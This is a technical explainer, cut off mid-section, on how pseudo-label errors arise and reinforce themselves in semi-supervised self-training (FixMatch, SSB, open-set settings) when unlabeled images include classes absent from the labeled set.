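# How pseudo-label errors spread in self-training when unlabeled data contain unseen classes

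## Self-training, consistency regularization and the assumption of shared classes

Self-training is a technique of semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A classifier first learns from the labeled examples, then predicts a class for each unlabeled example. Its more confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, join the training data as if a person had supplied them. The idea dates from the 1960s. Self-training assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to one of the classes in the labeled set. If the unlabeled data also contain examples of other classes (unseen classes), every pseudo-label those examples receive is wrong, and the classifier trains on its own mistakes.

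The technique is appealing because labeling a large collection by hand takes time and money. *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (Chen, Mancini et al., 2022) adds that privacy, security and ethics rules can forbid labeling altogether, while cheap cameras and the web have made unlabeled images easy to get. For some medical data, a label even requires an invasive test (Oliver, Odena et al., *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, 2018). A typical project therefore has a few hundred or a few thousand labeled samples and a much larger unlabeled pool that nobody has looked through.

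### The classifier and its loss

Take a neural network that sorts images into $K$ classes. For an image $x$ it computes one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $p_k$ are positive and sum to one. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes (cat, dog, horse) and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the model predicts "cat" with confidence 0.936. Raising the cat score to 5 increases the confidence to about 0.976.

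A label enters training as a one-hot vector $y$, with a 1 at the true class and 0 everywhere else. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between label and prediction,

$$H(y, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k,$$

which for a one-hot label is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeled class. (The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* derives it from maximum likelihood.) In the example the loss is 0.07 if the label is "cat" and 4.07 if it is "horse". A confident prediction that disagrees with its label therefore produces a large correction. The formula makes no distinction between a label from a human annotator and one from the model.

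### Pseudo-labeling, step by step

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, set out the classic loop, which in slightly simplified form runs as follows.

1. Train the classifier on the labeled set.
2. Apply it to every sample in the unlabeled pool, and note the top class and its probability.
3. If that probability reaches a confidence threshold $\tau$, adopt the top class as the sample's pseudo-label and move the sample from the pool into the training set.
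4. Train a new classifier on the labeled and pseudo-labeled samples together. The loss is the average cross-entropy on the labeled samples plus a weight $\gamma$ times the average on the pseudo-labeled ones, usually with a penalty on large parameters.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty or no remaining sample reaches the threshold.

Self-training is usually justified by the assumption that samples of one class form dense clusters with sparse regions between them. A good decision boundary runs through the sparse regions, and the classifier makes most of its errors close to the boundary. Confident predictions are then mostly correct, and training on them pushes the boundary away from the clusters. According to Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, self-training can match training on the true labels when the high-confidence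 predictions are correct and the updated model grows more confident on the rest of the unlabeled data. The first condition cannot hold for a sample from an unseen class, whatever the confidence threshold.

The threshold is hard to set even when all classes are shared. A high value leaves few samples to learn from, and a low one lets errors in. The best value may also change from round to round. According to Amini and colleagues, labeling the whole pool at once without a threshold brings little, because the new classifier then performs just like the old one. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues support this. They fine-tuned large pretrained vision models on six image datasets, with two amounts of labeled data for each, and used every pseudo-label in a single round. Pseudo-labels from one fine-tuned model changed average accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.1 points compared with the same model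 trained on the labeled samples alone. When several differently pretrained and fine-tuned models voted on each pseudo-label, the gain was 4.8 to 9.9 points. Self-training still seems to help modern pretrained models, but mostly when the pseudo-labels carry information that the model being trained did not already have.

For deep networks, the usual starting point is *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), which differs from the classic loop above in two ways. First, it recomputes the pseudo-labels at every weight update, so a wrong label can change later, whereas the classic loop never changes the label of a sample that has left the pool. Second, it uses no confidence threshold, although later papers often describe it as if it did. Every unlabeled sample gets its top predicted class as a label from the start. To protect early training, the weight on the unlabeled loss stays at zero for the first 100 epochs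 and then gradually rises to 3 by epoch 600.

On handwritten digits with 100 labels, pseudo-labeling cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. With 600 labels, pseudo-labeling lowered the average entropy on the unlabeled digits from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Lee thinks the method works because it makes the model more confident about the unlabeled data. Every unlabeled image was one of the ten digits, so the model mostly became more confident in the correct class.

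### Consistency regularization and FixMatch

Consistency regularization draws on unlabeled data without needing a label at all. Its premise is that a small change to an image, such as a flip, a shift or some added noise, does not change what the image shows, so the model's prediction should stay the same. Training then penalizes any difference between the predictions for two altered versions of one image:

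$$\sum_{b} \lVert p(\alpha(u_b)) - p(\alpha(u_b)) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $u_b$ is an unlabeled image, $p(\cdot)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\alpha$ is a random alteration. The two terms are written the same way, but their values differ because $\alpha$ is sampled separately for each. Other variants perturb the network instead of the image, or compare the current model with an average of its earlier versions.

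FixMatch joins this idea to pseudo-labeling. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, presented it as a simplification of the methods of the day, and it has since become a common base for work on unseen classes. Each training step uses $B$ labeled images $x_b$ with labels $y_b$, and $\mu B$ unlabeled images $u_b$. The loss on the labeled images is ordinary cross-entropy on lightly altered copies:

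$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(y_b,\, p(\alpha(x_b))\big)$$

For the unlabeled images the model first predicts on a weakly altered copy, $q_b = p(\alpha(u_b))$, and takes the top class $\hat{q}_b = \arg\max(q_b)$ as the pseudo-label. It then trains on a strongly altered copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ of the same image:

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\, p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

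The whole loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$. Its parts do the following work.

- **The weak copy** makes the label. The weak alteration is a random horizontal flip and a shift of up to 12.5% of the image, mild enough that the prediction should be about as reliable as on the original.
- **The strong copy** receives the training. The strong alteration applies heavy random distortions of the image and then Cutout, which blanks out a square patch. Since the model often predicts something else on this copy, there is a difference to learn from.
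- **The indicator** $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the confidence on the weak copy reaches $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With the default $\tau = 0.95$, the cat image above with confidence 0.936 adds nothing to the loss, and the version with 0.976 counts in full.
- **The weight** $\lambda_u$ sets how much the unlabeled loss counts against the labeled one. The default is 1.

The sum includes only the images that pass the threshold, but it is divided by $\mu B$, the total number of unlabeled images in the batch. Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so $\ell_u$ starts small and grows without any adjustment as more images pass. Sohn and colleagues suspect that this is why FixMatch doesn't need to increase the weight on the unlabeled loss during training, as Lee did. With their defaults of $B = 64$ and $\mu = 7$, each step draws 448 unlabeled images, and once most of them pass, the pseudo-labels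 far outnumber the 64 human labels.

With 250 labeled images, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 88.61% with only 40. It needed both the weakly and the strongly altered copy. When the researchers also used strong alteration to make the label, training diverged early. When they used weak alteration for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to random guessing. Lowering the threshold much below 0.95 reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and the researchers concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

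### The assumption of shared classes

Every method so far gives an unlabeled image one of the $K$ labeled classes, or a probability distribution over those classes. This makes sense only if the image belongs to one of them. He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, write this assumption as $\mathcal{Y}_L \equiv \mathcal{Y}_U$, where $\mathcal{Y}_L$ and $\mathcal{Y}_U$ are the sets of classes in the labeled and unlabeled data. Researchers call semi-supervised learning under this assumption closed-set.

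For a long time, the standard experiments could not show what happens when unlabeled data contain unseen classes. Researchers made the unlabeled set by discarding most of the labels from a fully labeled dataset, so it had the same classes as the labeled data. Oliver and colleagues contrast this with someone who wants to tell ten faces apart, has a few photographs of each person, and adds a large set of photographs of random people, hardly any of which will show one of the ten.

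Real unlabeled collections often contain classes that the labeled set lacks. *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the lack of human checking. People gather unlabeled images by crawling the web with keywords, and the results cover broader concepts than the labeled set. Checking every image by hand would solve the problem but defeat the purpose of using unlabeled data. Suppose a project wants to recognize six kinds of animal, including horses, and someone searches for "mustang" to get more horse pictures. The search also returns many pictures of Ford Mustangs, and because nobody sorts the results, the cars go into the unlabeled pool.

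Oliver and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, to build a controlled version of this situation. The labeled set has 400 images each of birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. The unlabeled pool always holds four classes, and the researchers replace animal classes with vehicle classes one at a time. *Fix-A-Step* (2022) lists the classes for the milder cases, and *RealMix* (2019) describes the extreme one, where all four are vehicles.

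| Unseen-class share of the pool | Classes in the unlabeled pool |
|---|---|
| 0% | deer, dog, frog, horse |
| 25% | airplane, dog, frog, horse |
| 50% | airplane, car, frog, horse |
| 100% | airplane, car, ship, truck |

The classes in the pool are equally frequent, so if one of the four is a vehicle class, a quarter of the unlabeled images are vehicles. Birds and cats never appear in the pool, so even the 0% row departs slightly from the strict assumption that the two sets of classes are identical. Pseudo-labeling depends on a weaker requirement, that the pool contain no class missing from the labeled set. Leaving cats out of the pool gives the model less practice at recognizing them, while any pseudo-label given to an airplane is false.

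In one experiment, an unlabeled pool with mismatched classes could leave the classifier less accurate than the labeled-only baseline, but *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) found that unseen classes are not always harmful and sometimes help. STL-10, one of the benchmarks used to test FixMatch, breaks the assumption that labeled and unlabeled data share the same classes. It has 5,000 labeled images in ten classes and 100,000 unlabeled images, some of which come from outside the labeled distribution. FixMatch still reached 5.17% error on it with 1,000 labels.

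### Three settings that admit unseen classes

Researchers who accept that unseen classes exist must then decide what the trained model should do with examples from them. The literature has three main approaches, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Setting | Classes in the unlabeled pool | What the model must do at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set semi-supervised learning | seen and unseen | classify the seen classes; under some test protocols, also mark everything else "unknown" |
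| Open-world semi-supervised learning | seen and unseen | classify the seen classes and sort the unseen ones into groups |
| Novel class discovery | unseen only | sort the unseen classes into groups |

Open-set semi-supervised learning treats unseen classes as a nuisance. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) defines it as ordinary semi-supervised learning with an uncurated unlabeled pool that includes samples from outside the labeled categories. The goal is a good classifier for the seen classes, and Guo and colleagues add that even in the worst case it should do no worse than the labeled-only baseline. Papers differ on whether the test data also contain unseen classes. *Towards Unbiased Training in Federated Open-world Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is inconsistent on this point, with a table in which the model detects and rejects unseen classes at test time and a text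 that confines those classes to the training data. Which accuracy a paper reports depends on this choice. Closed-set accuracy counts only test samples from the seen classes, while open-set accuracy also counts samples from unseen classes, for which the correct answer is always "unknown".

In open-world semi-supervised learning, a model must separate the unseen classes from one another rather than put them all in a single "unknown" group. In the example with animals and vehicles, it would have to recognize a test image of a horse as a horse, group airplanes together, and keep them apart from trucks. He et al. treat this setting as equivalent to what other papers call generalized category discovery.

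In novel class discovery, neither the unlabeled pool nor the test contains seen classes. Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Class Discovery*, explain that the model uses the labeled classes only to learn what a class looks like. For example, a model trained on labeled animals would sort a pool containing only vehicles into four groups, and its accuracy on horses would not count. Most methods assume that the number of new classes is known in advance. The groups have no names, so the evaluator matches them to true classes in whichever way gives the most agreement before computing accuracy.

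The settings also need different output layers. The open-world network of Zhang, Ma and colleagues has an output for every class, seen or unseen, including one for airplane images. Plain FixMatch, run on an open-set pool, has outputs only for the labeled classes. Given an airplane image, its softmax divides all the probability among bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse, and if one of them gets 0.95 or more, the image enters training with that class as its pseudo-label.

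## What makes a pseudo-label wrong when the true class is missing

An airplane pseudo-labeled "bird" and a horse pseudo-labeled "deer" are both mislabeled, and the cross-entropy loss treats them alike. But only the horse has a correct class among the six animal outputs. Research on noisy labels makes the same distinction. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) calls noise closed-set when the true class is one of the known classes and open-set when it is not. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) gives an example of each: a chair labeled "table" in a furniture dataset, and a chair labeled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds.

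### Errors the model can correct and errors it cannot

The usual safeguards of self-training help correct the horse's label but do little for the airplane's. When the model keeps recomputing its pseudo-labels, as in Lee's version, it also keeps learning from the labeled horses, so the "deer" label may later change to "horse". The airplane's label can only change from one wrong class to another. Li, Qi and colleagues, in *IOMatch*, say this is why FixMatch loses accuracy on such data. Voting among several models, which greatly raised accuracy in the experiments of Zhang, Mai and colleagues, also fails here because every model chooses from the same six classes.

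A higher confidence threshold removes some of the horses labeled "deer", since wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones. For airplanes, the threshold only controls how many false labels get in. Let $u$ be the unseen-class share of the pool, $r_s$ and $r_u$ the fractions of seen-class and unseen-class samples that pass the threshold, and $a$ the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the seen-class samples that pass. The fraction of correct pseudo-labels is then

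$$\frac{(1-u)\,r_s\,a}{(1-u)\,r_s + u\,r_u}$$

Suppose half the unlabeled samples belong to unseen classes ($u = 0.5$) and the model is 95% accurate on the seen-class samples it accepts. If it accepts unseen-class samples at the same rate as seen-class ones, only 47.5% of the pseudo-labels are correct. If it accepts them one-fiftieth as often, about 93% are correct. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels therefore depends heavily on how confident the model is about images that fit none of its classes.

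### Why softmax can be confident about an unseen class

Softmax sets the ratio between the probabilities of two classes from the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{z_j - z_k}$$

Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax probabilities. The cat image from the previous section, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, had a confidence of 0.936. An image with scores of −6, −9 and −10 gets the same confidence, although those scores could be read as a poor fit to all three classes. The probabilities must sum to one over the $K$ seen classes, so they measure how well each class fits relative to the others, not whether any of them fits. With six classes, if the other five have equal scores, the top class reaches a probability of 0.95 when its score is about 4.55 ($\ln 95$) higher than theirs.

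Suppose an airplane gets a score of −1 for bird and −6 for each of the other five animals. Softmax gives "bird" a probability of 0.967, which passes FixMatch's threshold. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each score to a probability separately. It would give "bird" 0.27 and every other class about 0.002, so a classifier could reject the image for every class. A network with sigmoid outputs would learn different scores, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) draws the same contrast between a softmax network, which picks the best-matching known class, and a set of one-vs-rest outputs, which could reject the sample.

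According to *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), a threshold on softmax probability is not enough to detect unknown classes, because the normalization keeps the probability from decaying as inputs move away from the known data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that such a threshold helps somewhat but does not stop "fooling" images, which look nothing like the predicted class but still get a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

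The arithmetic makes high confidence possible, but whether it occurs depends on the features the classifier has learned. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the image contains a feature that tells cats from dogs. The airplane looks like neither animal, but training never required the model to use that fact. They tested several remedies, including larger models and more data, and argue that none removes the problem.

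Nothing in FixMatch's loss discourages confident predictions on images from unseen classes. Ideally, the model would spread its probability for an airplane evenly across the six animal classes, about 0.17 each, and FixMatch would then ignore the image. But the labeled loss never includes an airplane, and once an airplane image passes the confidence threshold, the unlabeled loss pushes the prediction further toward a single class.

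Still, networks are often, but not always, highly confident on images from unseen classes. The 2016 baseline study also found that correctly classified examples usually get higher softmax probabilities than unfamiliar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% at detecting unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset and the network, and concludes that it is more useful than its reputation suggests. In *C-Score* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues trained FixMatch with 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images and added images from six other sources to the unlabeled pool. Over the last ten epochs, the added images were only 1% to 5% as likely to pass the confidence threshold as the CIFAR-10 images.

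Even if a small fraction of unseen-class images are accepted for training, the false labels can add up because the unlabeled pool is much larger than the labeled set. If 5% of 20,000 such images are accepted, the model trains on 1,000 false labels.

### Whether a false seen-class label always does harm

Training on a false label usually hurts when the image belongs to a known class, as with a horse labeled "deer". The evidence is more mixed for images from outside the known classes. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) describes adding a large set of unrelated images to CIFAR-10, each with a random but fixed label from the ten classes. The researchers expected these labels to act as "poison", as wrong labels on images of the known classes do, but they did not. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) likewise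 found, in a test on a regression task, that closed-set errors did considerably more damage than open-set ones.

A plausible reason is where the mislabeled samples lie. A horse labeled "deer" lies among other horses, so fitting its label moves the boundary used to classify test images of horses. A mislabeled airplane may lie far from every animal, so fitting its label affects few test images. These results don't apply directly to self-training, though, because random labels are spread evenly over the classes, while pseudo-labels on unseen classes tend to concentrate on a few.

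Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, split each of five image datasets into seen and unseen classes and drew the whole unlabeled pool from the unseen ones. The labeled set had 400 images per seen class for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other datasets, and the pool had 20,000 images (40,000 for Tiny ImageNet). They then compared four ways of handling the pool.

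- **Omit it.** The model trains on the labeled images alone.
- **Remap it.** Every unseen class goes to a seen class of its own, so that all ships become "bird", all trucks become "cat" and so on. Since there are many possible pairings (360 for CIFAR-10 alone), the researchers tried ten random ones and reported the best.
- **Use one extra class.** All unseen-class images get the same additional label, which amounts to "other".
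- **Use the true labels.** Each unseen class gets an output of its own.

The test contained only seen classes. For the models with extra outputs, the researchers took the highest-scoring seen class as the prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the difference from the labeled-only baseline in parentheses.

| Dataset (seen/unseen classes) | Omitted | Remapped | One extra class | True labels |
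|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 76.21 | 75.99 (−0.22) | 77.95 (+1.74) | 79.25 (+3.04) |
| SVHN, house-number digits (6/4) | 88.33 | 84.40 (−3.93) | 88.31 (−0.02) | 92.07 (+3.74) |
| CIFAR-100 (50/50) | 58.68 | 50.52 (−8.16) | 58.76 (+0.08) | 63.90 (+5.22) |
| Tiny ImageNet (100/100) | 39.08 | 34.90 (−4.18) | 40.06 (+0.98) | 45.28 (+6.20) |
| ImageNet100 (50/50) | 48.12 | 45.60 (−2.52) | 49.56 (+1.44) | 55.96 (+7.84) |

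Four of the differences printed in the paper, the one for true labels on CIFAR-100 and all three for Tiny ImageNet, do not match its accuracies, so the differences here are calculated from the accuracies. Another table in the paper gives the Tiny ImageNet baseline as 39.66 instead of 39.08, which would change the three differences to −4.76, +0.40 and +5.62 but not their signs.

Remapping lost accuracy on all five datasets, even with the best of ten pairings. The loss on CIFAR-10 is about the size of the variation between runs, but the other four are clearly real. True labels gained on all five, by 3 to 8 points, so images of unseen classes do contain something useful for telling the seen classes apart. Han and colleagues suggest that learning to distinguish airplanes from trucks teaches the model to look for wings, which also helps with birds and dogs. A single extra class loses that information,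 and it made practically no difference on SVHN and CIFAR-100. (Several later methods try to build extra classes without knowing the true labels.)

Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that ordinary pseudo-labeling on unseen classes "may never help even if we do it perfectly". It gives all images of an unseen class the same label, but chooses that label at random. With 50 seen and 50 unseen classes, ten random pairings will hardly ever match most classes with ones they resemble. A classifier that labels the images itself instead chooses the class that fits each image best.

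### The opposite result

Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) report that confident pseudo-labels improve the seen-class classifier whether or not the samples come from seen classes. Their method, *SSB* ("Simple but Strong Baseline"), resembles many open-set methods in that a shared network turns each image into a list of features, which feed two branches, a classifier for the seen classes and a detector that decides whether the image belongs to any of them. Earlier methods used the detector to filter out unseen-class samples before training the classifier. SSB instead trains the classifier on every sample that the classifier labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. It also gives each branch two layers of its own, so that the two can use different features.

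The main tests use CIFAR-10, with the six animals as seen classes, 25 labeled images of each, and an unlabeled pool that contains all ten classes. With the separate layers in place, adding confident pseudo-labels raised seen-class accuracy from 78.47% to 91.65%. Cleaning the pool with the detector gave 47.20%, because the detector kept only 0.29% of the unlabeled images. Accuracy rose to 86.53% after the researchers tuned the detector to keep about as many seen-class images as the confidence rule did.

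Those comparisons mix two effects, since a filter also changes which seen-class images the classifier gets. In a cleaner test, Fan and colleagues used the true labels to remove all the pseudo-labeled vehicles and nothing else, and accuracy fell from 91.65% to 88.28%. Training on these images had therefore raised accuracy by 3.37 points, even though all their labels were false. This is one dataset and one choice of labeled images, but the standard deviation over three runs of SSB in this setting was only 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

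One proposed explanation is that many unseen-class images work like altered copies of seen-class ones. For example, the CIFAR-100 images with the most confident pseudo-label "sea" included pictures of other things with the sea in the background. These labels are wrong mainly because the dataset allows only one label per image, and a model may well learn something correct about the sea from them. But these were the five most confident images for the class, and typical wrong labels probably fit their images less well. On CIFAR-10, where the seen classes are animals and the unseen classes are vehicles, 58.30% of the samples that passed the threshold came from seen classes. The other 42% or so were vehicles, which make up four of the ten classes, so the threshold hardly filtered them out, and most of the trucks that were pseudo-labeled as animals can't have looked much like animals.

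### What could reconcile the two

The two experiments differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Han and colleagues, remapping | Fan and colleagues, SSB |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled pool | unseen classes only | seen and unseen classes |
| Source of the label | random pairing of classes | the classifier, image by image |
| Samples used | all | confidence of at least 0.95 |
| Image alteration | moderate | FixMatch's weak and strong copies |
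| Labeled images per class (CIFAR-10) | 400 | 25 |
| Compared with | labeled images alone | the same training without the unseen-class samples |

The separate layers are the easiest to rule out. Removing them lowers SSB's seen-class accuracy from 91.65% to 90.28%, but plain FixMatch, which has neither the layers nor the detector, reaches 91.94% in the same setting, compared with SSB's three-run average of 91.74%. The layers improve detection.

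A good part of the loss from remapping is due to how the labels are assigned and selected. Han and colleagues ran ordinary pseudo-labeling, with the classifier's own labels and a threshold, on the same all-unseen pools. On CIFAR-100 it reached 57.62%, about one point below the baseline, compared with eight points below for remapping. It also lost about one point on ImageNet100, and less than one on Tiny ImageNet, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, however, the classifier's own labels did worse than the remapped ones, reaching 73.97%. The classifier's own labels were thus mostly less harmful than arbitrary ones, but they did not help in any of these runs.

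Strong alteration by itself doesn't turn the loss into a gain either. When Han and colleagues used FixMatch's strong alteration for all images, the labeled-only baseline on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.21% to 83.75%, but pseudo-labeling on the all-unseen pool reached 81.62%, again a loss of about two points. Full FixMatch also trains the model to give a distorted image the same prediction as a clean one, which could be useful even if the label is nonsense, such as "bird" for an airplane. Han and colleagues also tried full FixMatch, but its training diverged on the all-unseen pool.

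The remaining explanation, and I think the most likely one, is that Fan's result depends on the seen-class samples in the pool. In an all-unseen pool, every pseudo-label is false, and only the small labeled set keeps the model's learned classes from shifting. In SSB's pool, the false pseudo-labels are mixed with a larger number of pseudo-labels on seen-class samples, most of which are correct.

 

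Accuracy can still fall when the unlabeled pool keeps all its seen-class samples. Chen, Fu and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in the pool and added as many from CIFAR-100, and FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71.34% to 62.53%. At the pass rates they measured, only about 2% of the pseudo-labels in the last epochs belonged to the added images, so the harm doesn't depend only on the number of false labels. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, which also held the seen-class data fixed, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 36.5% on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels.

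In both of these studies, FixMatch was weak before any unseen classes were added. Chen, Fu and colleagues got 71.34% with the same 40 labels that had given Sohn and colleagues 88.61%, and the 61.2% in the re-evaluation was slightly below its labeled-only baseline of 61.7%. Fan's classifier, by contrast, was above 90%. Perhaps only a model that already labels the seen classes well can tolerate images of unseen classes and even benefit from them. None of these studies varied the strength of the starting model separately, so this is a guess.

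False labels can make a model worse at separating seen from unseen classes, even where they improve seen-class accuracy. Fan and colleagues measured how well FixMatch's confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a random seen-class image gets a higher confidence than a random unseen-class one. Guessing gives 50%. FixMatch scored 87.80% on images from other datasets, which had never been in the unlabeled pool, but only 37.37% on the vehicles it had trained on as animals. In roughly 63% of those pairs, it was more confident about the vehicle than about the animal.

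## How wrong labels reinforce themselves over training

The misplaced confidence about vehicles that Fan and colleagues measured in FixMatch probably came from training on vehicle images. Training on a pseudo-label makes the model more confident in it, and a more confident model accepts more pseudo-labels. For example, an animal classifier that trains on airplanes pseudo-labeled as animals becomes more confident in those labels, and then accepts more airplanes as training examples.

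1. The model predicts a class for every image in the batch. One airplane gets "bird" with a probability of 0.95, and a similar airplane gets "bird" with 0.94.
2. The confidence threshold of 0.95 admits the airplane at 0.95 and keeps out the one at 0.94.
3. The training step raises the "bird" score of the admitted airplane.
4. All images pass through the same weights, so the step also raises the "bird" score of similar images, including the airplane at 0.94.
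5. On a later pass that airplane reaches 0.95 too. The model now trains on two false labels that push its weights in the same direction, and more airplanes come within reach of the threshold.

A correct pseudo-label starts the same loop, and self-training works because of it.

### Confirmation bias

Researchers call the harmful version of this loop confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) defines it as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network grows more confident in its mistakes and becomes harder to change.

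They began with a plain form of self-training. A network trained on the labeled images for ten epochs, and its softmax output for each unlabeled image then became that image's pseudo-label. At the end of every epoch the researchers replaced the pseudo-labels with the latest outputs. They used no confidence threshold. To follow the loop, they measured how certain the network was about the $M$ images it got wrong in each epoch:

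$$r = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_k(x_i)$$

With ten classes, $r$ is 2.30 if the network gives every class equal probability, and about 4.68 if it gives one class a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally. Under plain self-training, $r$ rose sharply during training, so the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions.

Arazo and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and the same blend of their labels:

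$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

Here $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck, so the network is rarely trained to put all its probability on one class.

The other remedy is a minimum number of labeled images in each batch. With 500 labeled images in CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, a random batch contains about one labeled image. If $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled images, and $\bar\ell_l$ and $\bar\ell_u$ their average losses, the total loss is

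$$N_l\,\bar\ell_l + N_u\,\bar\ell_u$$

When $N_u$ is far larger than $N_l$, the pseudo-labels influence training much more than the human labels do. Repeating labeled images so that every batch contains at least 16 of them corrects this imbalance. The table gives the validation error in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
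| Plain self-training | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, plain self-training may well have done worse than training on the labels alone, which gave a test error of 43.64%. The comparison is rough because the labels-only network used stronger regularization. Each remedy on its own cut the error by 17 to 20 points, but the network trained properly only when the remedies were combined.

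Only part of this improvement comes from weakening the loop. Mixup also cut the error of the labeled-only network from 43.64% to 37.60%, and that network had no pseudo-labels to overfit. The certainty measure doesn't fully explain the improvement either. With 500 labels, $r$ was only slightly lower for the combination than for mixup alone, yet the error was less than half as large. The remedies also depend on the network. On a smaller architecture, a Wide ResNet, the combination still left an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labeled images. Adding dropout and more image alteration reduced the error to 10.94%.

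Later studies also find that the loop does the most damage when the model starts out weak. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and finds that this accuracy drops abruptly as labeled data become scarce. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) studies a slower loop, in which a finished "teacher" model labels the pool, a "student" trains on those labels, and the student becomes the next teacher. It reports that accuracy stops improving after a few rounds. The students beat their first teacher on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, where that teacher had an accuracy of 63.9%, students trained on its one-hot pseudo-labels reached only 59.24%, even though the pool contained no unseen classes.

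Many methods try to stabilize self-training by generating pseudo-labels with a running average of the model's past weights. *CLS* (2022) argues that this can worsen errors, because training keeps pulling the current model's predictions toward those of the averaged model. Misclassifications then accumulate and may become irreversible.

It is unclear how well the two remedies work with unseen classes, since Arazo and colleagues tested none. Results for MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that includes mixup, provide limited evidence. Han and colleagues ran it on their CIFAR-10 split with an unlabeled pool made up entirely of vehicles. It reached 75.85%, close to the labeled-only baseline, while ordinary pseudo-labeling fell about two points below that baseline. With FixMatch's strong image alteration, MixMatch reached only 69.33%, about 14 points below the baseline for that setup. Mixup may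 have kept training stable, as Han and colleagues suggest, but it did not prevent the vehicles from lowering accuracy.

### The loop in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented starting values. A classifier has two seen classes, bird and dog. Let $m$ be the bird score minus the dog score, which makes the probability of "bird" $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the label "bird" it is $p-1$ on the bird score and $1-p$ on the dog score. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these values, so the bird score rises by $1-p$, the dog score falls by $1-p$, and the gap grows by

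$$\Delta m = 2(1-p)$$

In a real network, training changes the scores by changing the weights, so a step on one image also changes the scores of others. If $h_i$ is the feature vector that the network computes for image $i$, updating the last layer on image $i$ changes the scores of image $j$ in proportion to the dot product $h_i \cdot h_j$. When two images have similar features, a step on one therefore produces most of the same score change in the other.

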